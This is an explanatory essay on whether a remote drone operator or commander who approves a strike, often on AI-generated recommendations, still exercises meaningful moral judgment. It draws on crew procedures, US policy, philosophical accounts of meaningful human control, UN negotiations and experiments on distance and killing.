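# Does a remote human in the loop still exercise meaningful moral judgment?

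## How a remote strike is decided and who is in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who must approve an action before a system carries it out. Armed forces use the phrase to promise that a person will approve a strike first, though software may help find the target and a machine may carry the missile there. AI developers make a similar promise about programs that act on a user's behalf. In a mid-2026 statement for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a US Defense Department official said that department policy includes "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software.

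The case for keeping a human in the loop rests on the assumption that requiring a person's approval preserves moral judgment, which here means weighing the reasons for and against harming someone in a way that could change what happens. A person who must approve a strike can refuse. But an institution can log approvals and not the weighing behind them, so it can have many approvals with very little moral judgment. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that the phrase "human in the loop" creates "a false sense of security", because putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk.

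Armed drone crews have the longest record of approving lethal action remotely. *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, a review of research on the crews' mental health by Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues, reports that daily US Air Force drone patrols rose from 5 in 2004 to 65 in 2014. In Afghanistan alone, drones carried out roughly 5,900 strikes between January 2015 and January 2019.

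### The aircraft and its crew

The standard US armed drone is the MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller aircraft 36 feet long that can carry up to eight Hellfire missiles. In *Moralities of Drone Violence*, Enemark (2023) emphasizes that users of such aircraft can see a person in another part of the world and kill them in near-real time. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*, the crew sees through daylight, low-light and infrared cameras, in separate video streams or one fused picture, and can follow people on foot by radar. A laser marks the spot a missile homes in on.

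Signals can take several seconds to cross the satellite link, which makes landing from another continent risky. A launch and recovery crew near the runway therefore launches the aircraft, hands control to a mission crew, usually in the United States, and later takes control back to land it.

According to the U.S. Air Force, the three members of the mission crew share one control station. The pilot is a commissioned officer who flies the aircraft and releases weapons once authorised. The sensor operator works the cameras and the laser, and often steers the missile onto the target. *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds* (Sixta Rinehart, 2026), which draws on interviews at several air bases, reports that many sensor operators enlist straight from high school, some at 17. The mission intelligence coordinator communicates with the analysts and agencies outside the room.

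### One strike, from the first report to the last look

A strike begins with a report that someone is worth watching, which may come from an intercepted call, an informant or another aircraft's footage. Sixta Rinehart distinguishes personality strikes, which target a person whom intelligence has identified, from signature strikes, which target someone whose pattern of behaviour leads analysts to infer that he belongs to an armed group. The crew in a personality strike mostly has to establish that this is the right man, whereas in a signature strike what the crew sees him do is a large part of the evidence against him.

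The crew then watches the man, sometimes for weeks. They learn where he sleeps, who visits and when his family is at home. The military calls this his pattern of life. Video analysts at other bases follow the same feed and type what they see into a chat channel, and the coordinator passes on what the pilot and sensor operator need. The analysts do not control the aircraft, but they can replay a clip and argue about whether an object is a rifle or a shovel.

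A commander decides whether to strike, using the intelligence file, the video and an estimate of likely harm to civilians. A legal adviser, normally a military lawyer, advises on whether the target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain. Approval can come from as high as the president, as when Trump authorised the January 2020 strike in which a Reaper crew killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and nine other people near Baghdad airport. Enemark notes that it remains unclear whether the crew understood the strike as an act of war, the prevention of an imminent attack, or a punishment. This uncertainty makes it harder to argue that the crew's consent carries moral weight.

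When a strike supports troops on the ground, the last clearance usually comes from a joint terminal attack controller, a specialist who directs aircraft onto targets on the troops' behalf. The controller may see things the camera doesn't show, such as where friendly soldiers are. The controller sends a standard attack briefing, called a "nine-line", and then gives permission to fire by saying "cleared hot". In the sequence described in *Cleared hot*, an Air Force account by Thompson, the crew observes the target and waits, the controller confirms the target and clears the attack, and the crew goes through its checklists. By then, most of the remaining work concerns the weapon rather than the person targeted.

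The pilot releases the missile and the sensor operator holds the laser on the target until impact. Afterwards the crew counts the dead and checks who they were. Sixta Rinehart writes that the crew can zoom in to within roughly ten feet of the site.

A Reaper sensor operator whom Norrholm and colleagues call Tom went through this sequence. His crew had watched one man for several weeks when the nine-line and the clearance came, and Tom guided a Hellfire into the man's farmhouse. A wounded figure then came out of the back, carrying a toddler who was not moving. This is the account of one veteran who sought treatment, so it can't show how often such things happen. It does show that a crew can watch a man for weeks before a strike is approved and see a child only after the missile hits.

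Not every crew member watches a target for weeks before a strike. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For MQ-9 Crews, 2019 is Time to Reap Just Rewards*, an Air Force training commander described a 23-year-old pilot who received a nine-line attack briefing on first sitting down at the controls and fired less than ten minutes later. Any judgment the pilot made must have rested largely on what other people had seen.

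Several of these people can stop a strike directly. The commander can withdraw approval, the controller can withhold clearance or call an abort, and the pilot can decline to release. Until the missile lands, the sensor operator can in principle divert it by moving the laser spot onto empty ground. The coordinator, the analysts and the lawyer cannot stop a strike themselves. They have to tell someone who can, for example, that there is a child in the yard, and that person has to hear it in time and believe it. Rank also complicates speaking up inside the control station. The sensor operator, who may have the closest view of anyone, is a junior enlisted member addressing an officer, and the two often don't know in advance that they will be working together.

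The wording "the human in the loop" is therefore misleading, because it implies that only one person approves a strike. The pilot's trigger pull, the controller's clearance and the commander's order are all approvals, and each relies on the others. To assess the claim that a human approves every strike, a reader needs to know which person is meant and what information that person had.

### Where software now enters

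None of the steps above needs AI. Software has come in mostly at the early end, well before anyone says "cleared hot".

Automation began with the analysis of video. Object-recognition programs draw boxes around vehicles, people and buildings and label them, which analysts used to do by eye. The Pentagon's Maven project began this way. Other software now ranks targets and proposes ways to hit them. Tools like these are called decision-support systems. They gather data and recommend a target or an action, which a person then accepts or rejects.

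*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, sketches how a strike planned with such a system might run. Analysts ask for targets in an area. The system combines intercepted messages, satellite images and civilians' social media posts, and returns a ranked list of targets with the sources, a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the system matches aircraft with munitions. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for a new plan that uses only the aircraft already overhead. The new plan has a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of harm. The commander and the lawyer now have to weigh the chance of losing the target against the added risk to civilians.

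Somebody is clearly weighing reasons in that last step, but the software produced the target, the alternatives and the harm estimate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems structure the decision before the human enters it. Commanders have always chosen among options that somebody else prepared, but the software changes what they can do when they have doubts. A human analyst can explain over the phone why the building is a barracks, and will have to answer for that judgment later. A program can supply sources and a confidence figure, but these help only if they reflect how it reached its answer.

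The sketch is hypothetical, and the technical failures listed in the memo come from experiments, not battlefield records. But bad inputs to human decisions do occur in war. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date, according to NOTUS. This kind of mistake can happen without AI, and a person who approves a strike based on a wrong label is still in the loop.

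In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to wider use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's reading of internal documents. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options* (Tucker, 2026) reported on a tool meant to produce target options "within seconds". By September, critics at a Washington hearing were warning that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

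### In the loop and on the loop

A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in to stop it. If that person does nothing, the strike goes ahead, whereas with a human in the loop there is no strike unless the person acts.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories. A human is in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. These include "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves once someone has picked the target. A human is on the loop for operator-supervised autonomous weapons, and out of the loop for weapons that select and engage targets with no further human input.

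A drone's hardware does not determine which category applies. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can run a whole mission by itself. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final decision on whether to engage, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. That requirement puts the operator in the loop, but a change of procedure could take the operator out of it without any change to the aircraft.

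An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target, while a decision-support system only makes recommendations. So a Reaper strike that starts with a program's ranked list and ends with a pilot pulling the trigger has a human in the loop by any of these definitions, even if the program did most of the choosing.

### Why Directive 3000.09 covers one and not the other

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think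 tank CSIS, notes that the version before 2023 did not require a human in the loop and that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. The official who told NOTUS that the directive maintains a human operator in the loop overstated what it requires. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment in the directive means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control.

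The directive leaves a gap for decision-support systems because it applies to weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It therefore does not cover a program that recommends a target to a commander. This is a little odd, because the glossary counts cueing potential targets to an operator and prioritising selected ones among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive thus covers ranking software built into a weapon but not the same software running on a headquarters server. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided ones, which would seem to include a Hellfire that a sensor operator steers. The directive binds only the Defense Department, and Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that this leaves out the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

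The directive's purpose helps explain the line. It aims to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or things that commanders and operators did not intend to target. Its concern is a weapon that attacks the wrong target by itself. When software only recommends a target, a person forms the intention, so on a literal reading, a commander who approves a strike on the wrong building because of bad advice still intended that engagement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think decision-support systems escaped scrutiny for much the same reason, because policymakers presumed that tools which shape the use of force without executing it leave human judgment intact. They call that presumption flawed.

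The directive may change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, but that deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published replacement. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose that the new version count targeting software as a weapon system. But their definition still depends on whether software can engage targets without further human intervention, so it could exclude a tool that only recommends them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways address the problem more directly by proposing that the directive require one accountable person to be named for each engagement that relies on AI-generated targets, and require operators to review every such target carefully.

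The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law for military AI as well as for autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS notes that the bill does not specify what such judgment would involve.

Asking whether a remote approver exercises meaningful moral judgment means asking what that person can see and understand from thousands of miles away, and how long they have to look. It also means asking whether they would notice when the machine is wrong, be free to refuse, and feel answerable for the death.

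## What an operator must be able to do for approval to count as moral judgment

A drone pilot who must pull the trigger before a missile launches is in the loop, whatever the pilot is thinking. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare such a person to a gate, and count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine" it is. But they add that people also need the capacities, information and authority to make their position effective.

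This extra requirement is usually called meaningful human control. It means that people must have enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon to answer for what it does. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. Within a year the phrase was central to UN debates on autonomous weapons. It still has no agreed definition, and the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

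### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define "meaningful human control" precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). On that theory, people are responsible for an action when it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that they have made their own.

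Fischer and Ravizza test whether a way of deciding responds to reasons by holding it fixed and imagining that the reasons were different. The person must recognise reasons, including moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense. A pilot who would hold fire on seeing one child but not on seeing two fails this requirement. The person must also be able to act on reasons, but this requirement is weaker, and is met if at least one good reason would have led them to act differently. People take ownership of a way of deciding by seeing themselves as the source of their actions and as fair targets for praise and blame.

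Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions on a whole system, meaning the machine together with the people and the organisation around it. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A missile that flies on into a truck after the men inside have surrendered fails this condition, even if a person launched it. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible. An air force would fail this condition if its crews approved targets without understanding how the software picks them, while its engineers understood the software but didn't know how crews used it.

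These conditions are too broad for judging a remote approver because a system could satisfy them without one. Software that reliably called off strikes when a child appeared would help a system meet the tracking condition, and the responsible person could be a commander who had gone home hours earlier. The underlying theory is also too lenient for this purpose, because Fischer and Ravizza wanted to know when someone deserves blame. They hold that a person can be responsible for an action that somebody else would otherwise have forced. An operator whose refusal the commander would have overruled may therefore share the blame for a bad strike, even though refusing would not have prevented it.

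### Five conditions for the person who approves

A remote operator's weighing of reasons counts as moral judgment only if it could change what happens. Five conditions follow.

1. The operator sees the facts that matter morally. Nobody can respond to a reason they have no way of learning about. In a strike these facts include who the target is, what he is doing, who else is nearby and what the strike is for.
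2. The operator has the time and attention to weigh those facts. Liu and Xu cite a definition of meaningful human control on which people must be able to make informed choices within an adequate time. Four minutes is less than it sounds if the weapon checklist takes up three of them.
3. The operator weighs the machine's advice instead of adopting it. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgment alongside a machine from people who form it through one. A radiologist who looks at a scan, the software's flags and the patient's history keeps a separate view. A surgeon who sees the organs through an augmented-reality overlay does not, and is badly placed to notice an error in the overlay, however good the surgery.
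4. The operator can refuse, and a refusal makes a difference. A "no" that only produces a second request to somebody more willing does not meet this condition.
5. The operator regards the decision as their own.

The last of these is the most open to dispute, because an operator could weigh the facts with great care while thinking of the strike as the commander's decision. But an operator who thinks that way has less reason to study the screen closely or to argue, and the tracing condition requires someone who accepts having to answer for the result.

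All five abilities are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the strike. A crew needs to see much less to responsibly attack a tank in open desert than to attack a man in a farmhouse.

### One strike request in two versions

The conditions suggest a test. If the morally important facts had been different, would the operator's answer have been different too?

In a hypothetical case, a Reaper crew is watching a pickup truck parked on a desert road. Software has matched it to a truck that carried a mortar team the day before and puts the chance of a correct match at 93 percent. It estimates that a strike would harm no civilians and recommends firing a Hellfire missile. The truck may leave within four minutes. In the first version, two men lift a mortar tube into the back and nobody else is near. In the second, a child climbs into the cab while the men are loading, but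 the software's output and the deadline are the same.

If the operator approves the first request, they pass the test by refusing the second, asking for a delay or getting the controller to look again. An operator who approves both or refuses both has given an answer that did not depend on the child, so a high number of refusals does not prove good judgment.

A careful operator might approve both requests for good reasons. If the mortar were about to fire on a crowded camp, a commander might conclude that the strike was justified despite the child. The two versions must therefore differ in a fact that should decide the answer under the rules for that strike. One pair of correct answers is also weak evidence, because an operator could get both right by luck. The test needs a series of cases, and most have to be simulated because nobody can repeat a real strike with one fact changed.

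The five conditions help to identify why an operator failed. The child may have been only a few grey pixels behind a windscreen. The operator may have spent the four minutes on the checklist, or seen a small figure but trusted the estimate of zero civilians over their own eyes. They may have said "possible child" and been told that the clearance stood. Or they may have seen everything clearly but thought that this sort of question was for the lawyer. These failures need different remedies, since a better camera would not help a sensor operator who is afraid to contradict an officer.

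The test can also vary things that should not matter. If an operator approves a request from a general but refuses the same request, with the same evidence, from a captain, the decision depends on rank.

Several people approve most strikes, so the test applies to each of them for the facts they can know. If only a video analyst at another base can see the child, the test is whether the analyst's typed warning would have changed the pilot's or the commander's answer. An arrangement with four approvers can fail if each assumes that somebody else has checked the cab.

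### Prediction and judgment

In the invented request, the software supplies two numbers and a recommendation. *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), an article on AI in war by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, offers a useful way to work out how much of the decision the software has made. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, such as whether this is the same truck or how many people are in a building, and "judgment" to mean deciding what matters and how much worse one outcome is than another. They argue that as machines make prediction easier, good data and human judgment become more valuable, so AI makes people more important in war.

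A prediction that the men are fighters cannot settle whether to strike, because the decision also depends on how the harm of a mistake compares with the good of a correct strike. Let *p* be the probability that the men are fighters, *G* the good that a correct strike does and *L* the harm that a mistaken one does, in the same units. The expected good outweighs the expected harm only if *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). Someone who thinks a mistaken strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good should want a probability above 90 percent, while someone who thinks it is ninety-nine times as bad should want more than 99 percent. A probability of 93 percent is enough for the first person but far too low for the second.

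This sum leaves out parts of the law of war, which forbids attacks aimed at civilians however much an army might gain from them. But it does show that whoever chose the score at which the software recommends a strike also chose a value for *L*, perhaps without thinking of it in those terms. An operator who simply accepts "93 percent, strike recommended" adopts that person's moral judgment along with the machine's prediction.

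The division is less clear when the software is an AI agent, a system that carries out a multi-step task using tools, with limited human direction. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) discusses agents built on large language models that would combine data from many sensors. Suppose a radar shows a vehicle moving at 45 miles per hour and a camera shows one at 38. The agent might treat these as the same vehicle and report only one. If a commander says that a hostage is on one of several trucks, the agent might select a truck because three cameras picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothes. The agent can also send a sensor to look again, and it can stop when it has enough evidence to recommend a target.

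How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, so an agent that decides when to stop looking is doing some of what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment. Davidovic concludes that human judgment becomes ineffectual in the parts of the process where such agents work, and that armed forces cannot justifiably use some of them in lethal settings. The argument is mostly about systems that armed forces are planning or testing, and Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far these uses have progressed in practice. The argument also seems to depend on what information reaches the commander. A commander can still ask whether there are two vehicles if shown the two conflicting speeds, but has no reason to if shown only a single dot on a map.

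### Judgment in advance, and "command" instead of "control"

Some people think it is a mistake to look for judgment at the moment of approval because the important moral choices come earlier, when people write the rules of engagement, set the software's thresholds and decide where a weapon may operate. Baum and Laux describe an "anticipatory" form of oversight in which people set limits before a system runs and revise them after seeing how it behaves. For example, people can adjust how readily a car triggers emergency braking, even though no driver can step in while it happens.

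Kate Devitt, a researcher on military autonomy, builds on the same idea in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), which proposes thinking about command instead of control. The proposal is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they later lose the ability to choose. A commander would similarly write an "advance control directive" for an autonomous system, with time to deliberate, and would answer for what the system then did. "Command" is a reasonable term here because commanders have always answered for actions they do not directly control. A careful decision made in advance may also be better than a hurried one made later.

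Judgment in advance is real judgment, and it can pass the counterfactual test if the commander would have issued a different directive had they expected families on the road. But it can take account only of facts that somebody foresaw. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying only civilians. An order about the bus that was right in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon. Baum and Laux also point out that advance limits shape the whole process but do not make anyone causally necessary to a particular decision.

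Another weakness of the comparison with command is that command works partly because soldiers use their own judgment. An officer who orders an attack on a building relies on soldiers who can notice a white flag in the window and hold their fire, and who may have to answer in court if they don't. If a machine replaces the soldiers, the person who wrote the directive has to supply all of that judgment beforehand.

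Judgment in advance may be enough for a ship's defences against incoming missiles, with no civilians for miles, but it is not enough for a strike on a man in a farmhouse. In either case, the institution should accurately describe the judgment that was made. "People approved the rules for strikes of this kind" may be true, and such approval may even be adequate, but it is a different claim from "a person judged this strike".

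### Outcomes for civilians, and people on the spot

A more radical objection is that an operator's moral judgment matters only for its effect on civilians. If a program with no human approver killed fewer bystanders than a conscientious crew, insisting on the crew's judgment would lead to more bystander deaths.

This is a strong argument about which system to use. Anyone who would accept extra civilian deaths to keep a person involved needs a very good reason. Peter Asaro offered one in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), arguing that people have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force without a human determination that the force is legitimate. People who care only about outcomes will reject that duty, but the five conditions do not depend on it. They test whether a person decides, as armed forces say, and that is a separate question from how many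 civilians a system kills.

Outcomes are also harder to separate from judgment than the objection assumes. Judging an outcome requires someone to decide whether a man who carries a rifle to guard his sheep counts as a civilian, and how many bystanders it is acceptable to put at risk for a given target. A good average record also reflects only the situations it covers. An approver who passes the counterfactual test provides some protection in situations missing from the training data, but that protection may not show up in the average until such a situation occurs.

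The last objection is that a drone crew shouldn't be held to a standard that soldiers on the spot often fail. A soldier at a checkpoint may be exhausted and frightened, with two seconds to decide about an approaching car. A drone crew is in no danger from the target and can sometimes watch for weeks, replay the video and consult a lawyer.

The soldier at a checkpoint and the remote crew should be held to the same standard. None of the five conditions requires physical presence, and a soldier with two seconds to decide plainly fails the one about time. Remote approval should be compared with what real soldiers do, not with what an ideal witness at the scene would do. The crew may meet some of the conditions better than the soldier does. But a soldier's bad judgment doesn't make a drone crew's unthinking approval a considered one. A frightened soldier also makes one mistake at one checkpoint,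 whereas a fault in targeting software can present the same mistake to every crew that uses it, and crews that approve whatever they receive won't catch it.

### What governments have agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use of these weapons within the law. The experts had reached only provisional consensus on the draft.

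The draft listed ways for states to do this. A human would assess the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics. States would limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. The weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, and people would be able to deactivate it in time. The draft also called for understandable interfaces, training, and steps against automation bias, which is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. These measures cover much of what an operator needs to know and some of the power an operator needs. The draft set no minimum time for a decision and did not protect a subordinate who refuses.

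In September 2025, states were still debating what the central phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news weekly, describes definitions that Pakistan proposed at that session. Human judgment would mean answering questions such as whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has done what is feasible to reduce it. Human control would mean the power to act on the answers by starting, stopping or changing an attack. Under these definitions, an operator who sees the child but cannot stop the missile has only judgment, while one who could stop it but never looks has only control.

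The experts adopted their final report on September 4, 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the report's description of such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari, who wrote the analysis, points out that this could include parts of a loose network of sensors and analytical software merely because they can feed an autonomous weapon. Targeting software might therefore meet the description in one network but not in another. The description would not cover a Reaper strike in which a pilot releases the missile.

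Several safeguards disappeared at that last session. 한겨레21 compared the final report with a June draft and found that it had dropped the requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how a weapon works. Also gone were the ban on using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, the limit on the number of attacks, and the rule against changing mission parameters without human approval. Israel had argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm before an attack, but does not require anyone to foresee a weapon's effects. The United States called the ban redundant. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without any delegation objecting. Weeks earlier, the ICRC had listed the ban and the four requirements among the elements that states must keep. Their loss weakens the tracing condition in particular, because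 a person can hardly answer for a weapon's behaviour if nobody has to be able to explain it.

Delegates also argued over word order. The June draft had "human judgement and control", but the final report has "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". In a statement recorded in a UN transcript, Turkey said it reads the phrase as creating no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct human control over a weapon in every phase of its use. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

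At the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended on November 21, 2026, the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law already covers the technology. The conference instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

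A binding text from the Geneva talks would apply to weapons that can attack without an operator's intervention. The laws of war already bind a crew that approves a strike that a program recommends, but the talks are not set to decide what that crew must see, weigh or be free to refuse before its approval counts as a judgment.

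## Checking what the operator can see and grasp from a distance

A remote operator can miss morally important facts in two ways. The operator may see the man on the screen only as a target and give no weight to his children or his daily routine. Or the operator may watch a person closely and still be wrong about who he is. In two of the best-documented failures, people watched for hours and misread what they saw, although most of the academic argument about drone crews concerns the worry that distance dulls the conscience.

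### The case that distance makes killing easier

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid condemning themselves when they do harm. In *Disengaging morality from robotic war* (2017), he applied eight of these mechanisms to drones. People can give a harmful act a worthy purpose, compare it with something worse, or call it by a harmless name. They can shift responsibility to their superiors or spread it across a group until nobody feels responsible. They can also ignore the damage, think of the victims as less than human, or blame them for bringing the harm on themselves.

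Bandura found most of these in the American drone programme. People in it call the intelligence summary on a suspect a "baseball card" and a successful strike a "touchdown" or a "jackpot". Officials often record dead bystanders as enemies killed in action unless evidence later shows otherwise. Supporters argue that drones are humane because other ways of fighting kill more civilians. Bandura replied that the commandos who killed Osama bin Laden spared the women and children in the compound, whereas a missile would not have.

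This is good evidence about how a government talks about its strikes, but weaker evidence about what a pilot perceives. Bandura acknowledged that secrecy had left little information about the pilots' attitudes, so he relied on their behaviour. He inferred that they must be turning their morality off and on because they kill on shift and then go home to their families. But a pilot who had weighed a strike carefully and thought it right would also go home after the shift. The mechanism of ignoring the damage also works best when the damage is out of sight, but Bandura conceded that drone crews see it "in gruesome detail".

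### Killing ladybugs by video link

Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, ran the first experiment on whether remoteness makes people more willing to kill. His team used ladybugs because people like them. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that 317 students each received ten ladybugs in clear capsules and a conveyor-belt machine that appeared to grind them up. Each student had to kill at least two and could kill all ten. The machine was fake, and no ladybugs died. Some students sat two feet from the machine. Others operated it from another room over a video link, and half of these believed it was on the other side of the country.

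The students in the same room killed fewer ladybugs than the students on the video link. Among the remote students, the believed distance made no significant difference, which surprised Rutchick, according to CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017). If the same holds for killing people, working behind a wall and a screen would make it easier, but another seven thousand miles would add very little, so a pilot in Nevada would find it about as easy as one in a cabin beside the runway in Afghanistan.

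Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), including Rutchick, repeated the 2017 experiment with the same procedure in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*. After they excluded ten students who had seen through the trick, 205 remained. The remote students killed an average of 4.96 ladybugs beyond the required two, against 4.37 for those in the room. That gap of 0.18 standard deviations is small and was not statistically significant. The remote students did feel less bad about the task. They averaged 5.06 on a nine-point scale of negative feeling, against 5.91 for the others, a significant gap of 0.42 standard deviations. The 2017 experiment had found a significant difference in killing but none in negative feeling.

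The experiment was too small for this to count as a refutation. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a gap of 0.40 standard deviations four times out of five. If the true gap in killing is 0.18, an experiment of this size would find it significant only about one time in four, and a reliable test would need nearly a thousand students. The confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.46, so the results are compatible with no effect on killing or a moderate one.

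Katz and colleagues suggest how remoteness could lead to more killing. Remote students felt further from the insects, people who felt further away felt less bad, and people who felt less bad killed more. But the students rated their feelings after they had finished, when someone who had killed eight ladybugs had a reason to report feeling fine about it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't be sure whether the feelings or the killing came first.

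The larger difficulty is that students in the ladybug task don't have to identify the right target, as a drone crew must. The experiments measure reluctance to kill, but a very reluctant operator can still judge badly.

Some simulated dilemmas come closer to measuring judgment. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes studies in which Federica Alfeo and colleagues asked people whether they would sacrifice one person to save five. In the first study, 261 participants were less willing to push the victim than to pull a lever. In the second, with 46 participants, the method was always a lever, and the researchers changed only how far away the victim appeared. People sacrificed distant victims more readily. Whether distance made these decisions better or worse depends on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Either way,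 the decisions fail the counterfactual test, because they changed with something that should not have mattered.

Petras, ten Oever and Jansma (2016), in *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*, looked for this effect in brain activity. Half of their 30 volunteers had to shoot soldiers but spare civilians in a virtual desert, while the other half only had to spot the soldiers. The volunteers saw the figures either from about two metres away or from above and further off. Electrical signs of attention and arousal were stronger at close range, but only in the shooters. The signal the researchers had expected to reveal moral conflict did not follow that pattern, and neither speed nor accuracy differed between the two views. Only the shooters heard the shot and saw their targets fall, and watching someone fall two metres away may be arousing in itself.

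What people believe about a person on a screen can change whether they let that person die. Christen, Narvaez and colleagues (2021), in *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, put 172 students and 75 US Air Force Academy cadets in a drone simulator. In the military version, a missile was already flying towards five supposed terrorists when headquarters announced that they were friendly soldiers. The participant had ten seconds to redirect it, which would kill one other person. Participants were less willing to redirect it when that person was a commander or a family member rather than a peer, and the military setting made this pattern stronger. The experiment did not compare near with far, so it doesn't show how much distance matters.

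### The distance paradox

*Drones, Distance, and Death*, a chapter on the ethics of distance, describes how its two writers witnessed the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, one from about three blocks away and the other from about a mile. Both saw objects falling from the north tower, but only one vividly perceived them as people. They attribute the difference to distance. A good zoom lens might have removed that difference, and the Reaper drone has a very good one.

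In *The Distance Paradox*, Peter Lee, who teaches politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, draws on fieldwork with two Royal Air Force (RAF) Reaper drone squadrons and 90 interviews with crew members and others around them. Lee argues that for about ninety years, aircrew moved further from the people they killed, physically and psychologically. A fighter pilot in the First World War fired from about a hundred yards. Bomber crews in the Second World War flew at up to 25,000 feet and could see a burning city but not the people in it. Reaper crews are further away than any of them, but at full zoom they see about as much as the First World War pilot did at a hundred yards.

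Drone crews also watch their targets for far longer than earlier aircrew did. A Reaper pilot told Lee about watching one man for weeks, until the crew knew when he ate and when he drove to the mosque. They saw him play with his children and help his wife around the compound. After the strike, they kept watching as others brought his body to his family. Lee argues that crews who have watched a man in this way cannot deny that he is a person as easily as earlier aircrew could.

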